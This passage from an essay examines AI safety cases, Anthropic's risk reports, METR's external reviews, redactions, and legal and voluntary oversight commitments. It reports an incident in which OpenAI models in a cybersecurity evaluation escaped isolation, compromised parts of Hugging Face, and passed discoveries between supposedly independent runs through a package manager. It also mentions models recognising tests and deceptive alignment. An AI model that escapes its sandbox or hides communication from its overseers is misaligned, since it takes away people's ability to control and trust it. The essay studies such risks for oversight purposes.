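No sub-claim is as strong as the claim it supports. Evidence can add up in this way, but only if the four lines of evidence are at least partly independent. Suppose one of them leaves a 20% chance of misalignment, and each of the other three alone would cut the odds to a third:

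```
starting odds                                1 to 4      20%
three independent cuts                       1 to 108    0.9%
one cut, because all three share a source    1 to 12     7.7%
```

These lines of evidence could share a weakness. If Anthropic's tests miss a kind of misalignment that earlier models also had, both the new test results and the experience with those models would be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude might find real faults in the argument, but it is Anthropic's own model and should not count as an independent assessor.

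The numbered claims make this section resemble a safety case more closely than a system card does. A developer publishes a system card with a model to report test results and safeguards. For example, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a summary by METR (2026) of tests on five tasks over ten business days. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary was not meant to verify compliance with a threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not cover the model's alignment.

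A risk report goes further by estimating how much danger a company's models pose at a particular date. But a "low" rating doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable or who accepted it. A full safety case would state the permitted use, connect every claim to its evidence, list the remaining doubts and specify what would reopen the decision. A risk report containing all of this would be a safety case, but test scores alone would not be enough, whatever the document was called.

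### METR's review of the February report

In an outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of the section on automated research and development but rejected the argument for it. Anthropic claimed in that section that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR saw the report, additional unpublished material, and some information from an earlier review.

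METR's main objection was to a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. The sample was small, the questions allowed only coarse answers, and the framing was poor. METR's own research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions, so seeing the individual answers would not have solved the problem. The summary of the results counted one missing answer as a "no".

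The missing answer probably mattered less than the sample size. Suppose ten people receive a question about whether the model can do a researcher's job, nine say no and one doesn't answer. Treat the nine as a random sample of a large workforce:

```
0 of 9 say yes     up to 1 − 0.05^(1/9)   = 28% might say yes
0 of 10 say yes    up to 1 − 0.05^(1/10)  = 26% might say yes
```

Correcting the count moves the limit by only two percentage points. Both figures also concern what staff believe the model can do, and the staff could all be wrong.

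METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't fully automate research, but AI could speed up research considerably before that point, which could contribute to the same danger. This objection is an undercutting defeater, because it would still apply even if every survey answer were correct.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the original report. It recommended running a larger survey with more detailed answers and collecting other evidence that could give earlier warning.

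In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR also assessed a version with changes that it expected Anthropic to publish, and still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. An assessor would return the lane-centring case for revision in this situation, where the claim is probably true but needs a better argument.

### Later reviews and redactions

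METR's access to the August report varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report, so the reviewers couldn't compare the report's claims with the underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

For automated research, METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was a large part of the reason. METR had said that the February argument left out this kind of partial speed-up.

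METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since the previous report, so anyone comparing the two reports has to check which threshold each conclusion uses.

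Although METR could now check much more, its readers could not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where they have to rely on METR's judgement. METR was uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

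Redaction on this scale is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to models. This makes it less dependent on a client than a paid assessor would be, but it still needs the companies' cooperation. According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not used it.

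### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

Some duties are already law. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

An audit can check whether a company followed its own framework or whether its models are safe enough. As with the audit of Waymo's safety-case process, passing the first check doesn't establish the second, so the content of the framework matters a great deal. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic, including that its compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. If he is right, an auditor who checked only that framework would have nothing to enforce on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's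 chief executive, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. An annual audit is also infrequent for a company that might train a model, use it internally and replace it within a year.

National rules could change these duties. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI supports mandatory national requirements that depend on a model's capabilities, and supports state laws until Congress acts. According to thezvi, a draft federal bill from Anthropic that leaked in the autumn would override much state law. A law like that could weaken or remove state duties before the first Illinois audit.

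The main commitments of September 2026 are voluntary. On 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. (The METR assessment was a separate arrangement that began earlier.)

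Critics told Krywko that this might not produce independent audits. Chiodo wanted auditors to have access to staff as well as documents, but worried that they would make friends in the company and hesitate to criticise it. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expected commercial and political interests to influence redactions. A second outsider, who does not work in the company's offices, could partly address the influence on redactions by comparing the full report with the public version and stating whether the redactions change its meaning.

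On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, so a company can ignore an auditor without breaking the law.

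OpenAI went further in a proposal, reported by InfoCom on 1 December, that would require companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to exceed a fixed level of capability. OpenAI suggests setting the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and partly by other evaluations. But its chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same score could therefore have very different capabilities. OpenAI also left open how the limits would be enforced.

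### Does the method transfer?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York argue that safety case methods from other industries apply to frontier AI, but that developers have adopted too few of them. They object that most frontier safety cases begin after training and rely on tests that found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument. If AI developers use the name "safety case" without such methods, the record of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust theirs.

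For weapons-related knowledge, Feakins and colleagues propose a safety argument that covers the model's whole life. The developer would filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model not to reveal what remains, control who has access, and keep checking the model after release. Someone responsible for the risk would then accept what was left or spend more to reduce it. Feakins and colleagues also reject a suggestion in earlier research that evidence about a company's organisation and culture matters only for weaker models. They argue that the safety of a more capable and less transparent model depends even more on the competence of the people in charge of it.

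They also respond to Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that, in established practice, collecting evidence about risk is a large part of making a safety case.

The sample argument by Feakins and colleagues has a clear structure, from a goal about catastrophic harm down to evidence from each stage of the model's life. But its results are placeholders, such as an "X%" reduction in harmful output. It also leaves open a choice between two definitions of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but doesn't. A team has to choose a definition before it can measure how well it has controlled the hazard. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may not work for frontier models, and that it is still unclear which hazardous events a case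 should include.

Long (2026), a PhD student in York's safety-assurance community, considers these gaps more serious. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* argues that applying the usual methods to an advanced AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific questions from agent foundations, a field that studies what an agent is and how it pursues goals. Engineers have to start by drawing the system boundary, and they can draw it too narrowly, such as around the lane detector alone, or so widely that they have to address risks they can't control.

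In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation bypassed their isolation and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks whether the agent was the model's weights, one running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group. The copies had used a software package manager as a message board to share discoveries between runs that were supposed to be independent. A safety case for a single copy would not have covered this sharing.

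The incident supports both sides. Analysts doing an ordinary hazard analysis could have asked whether the copies had any way to communicate, just as those analysing the steering should have asked whether a motor could bypass the torque limiter. But analysts can find a route this way without being able to predict how a group of models will use it. Long also points out that safety assurance usually covers harm from intended use, whereas frontier developers have to plan for people who attack the safeguards.

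Safety cases currently work best for narrow claims, such as that a model can't cause a particular harm or that a particular safeguard works, because a developer can specify the harm, try hard to cause it and record the result. For claims about a model's disposition, researchers still lack agreed definitions, and they lack tests that a model can't recognise as tests. A developer can still set out the full argument and mark the branches that depend on disposition as unsupported, and whoever decides on the next training run can then refuse to approve it.
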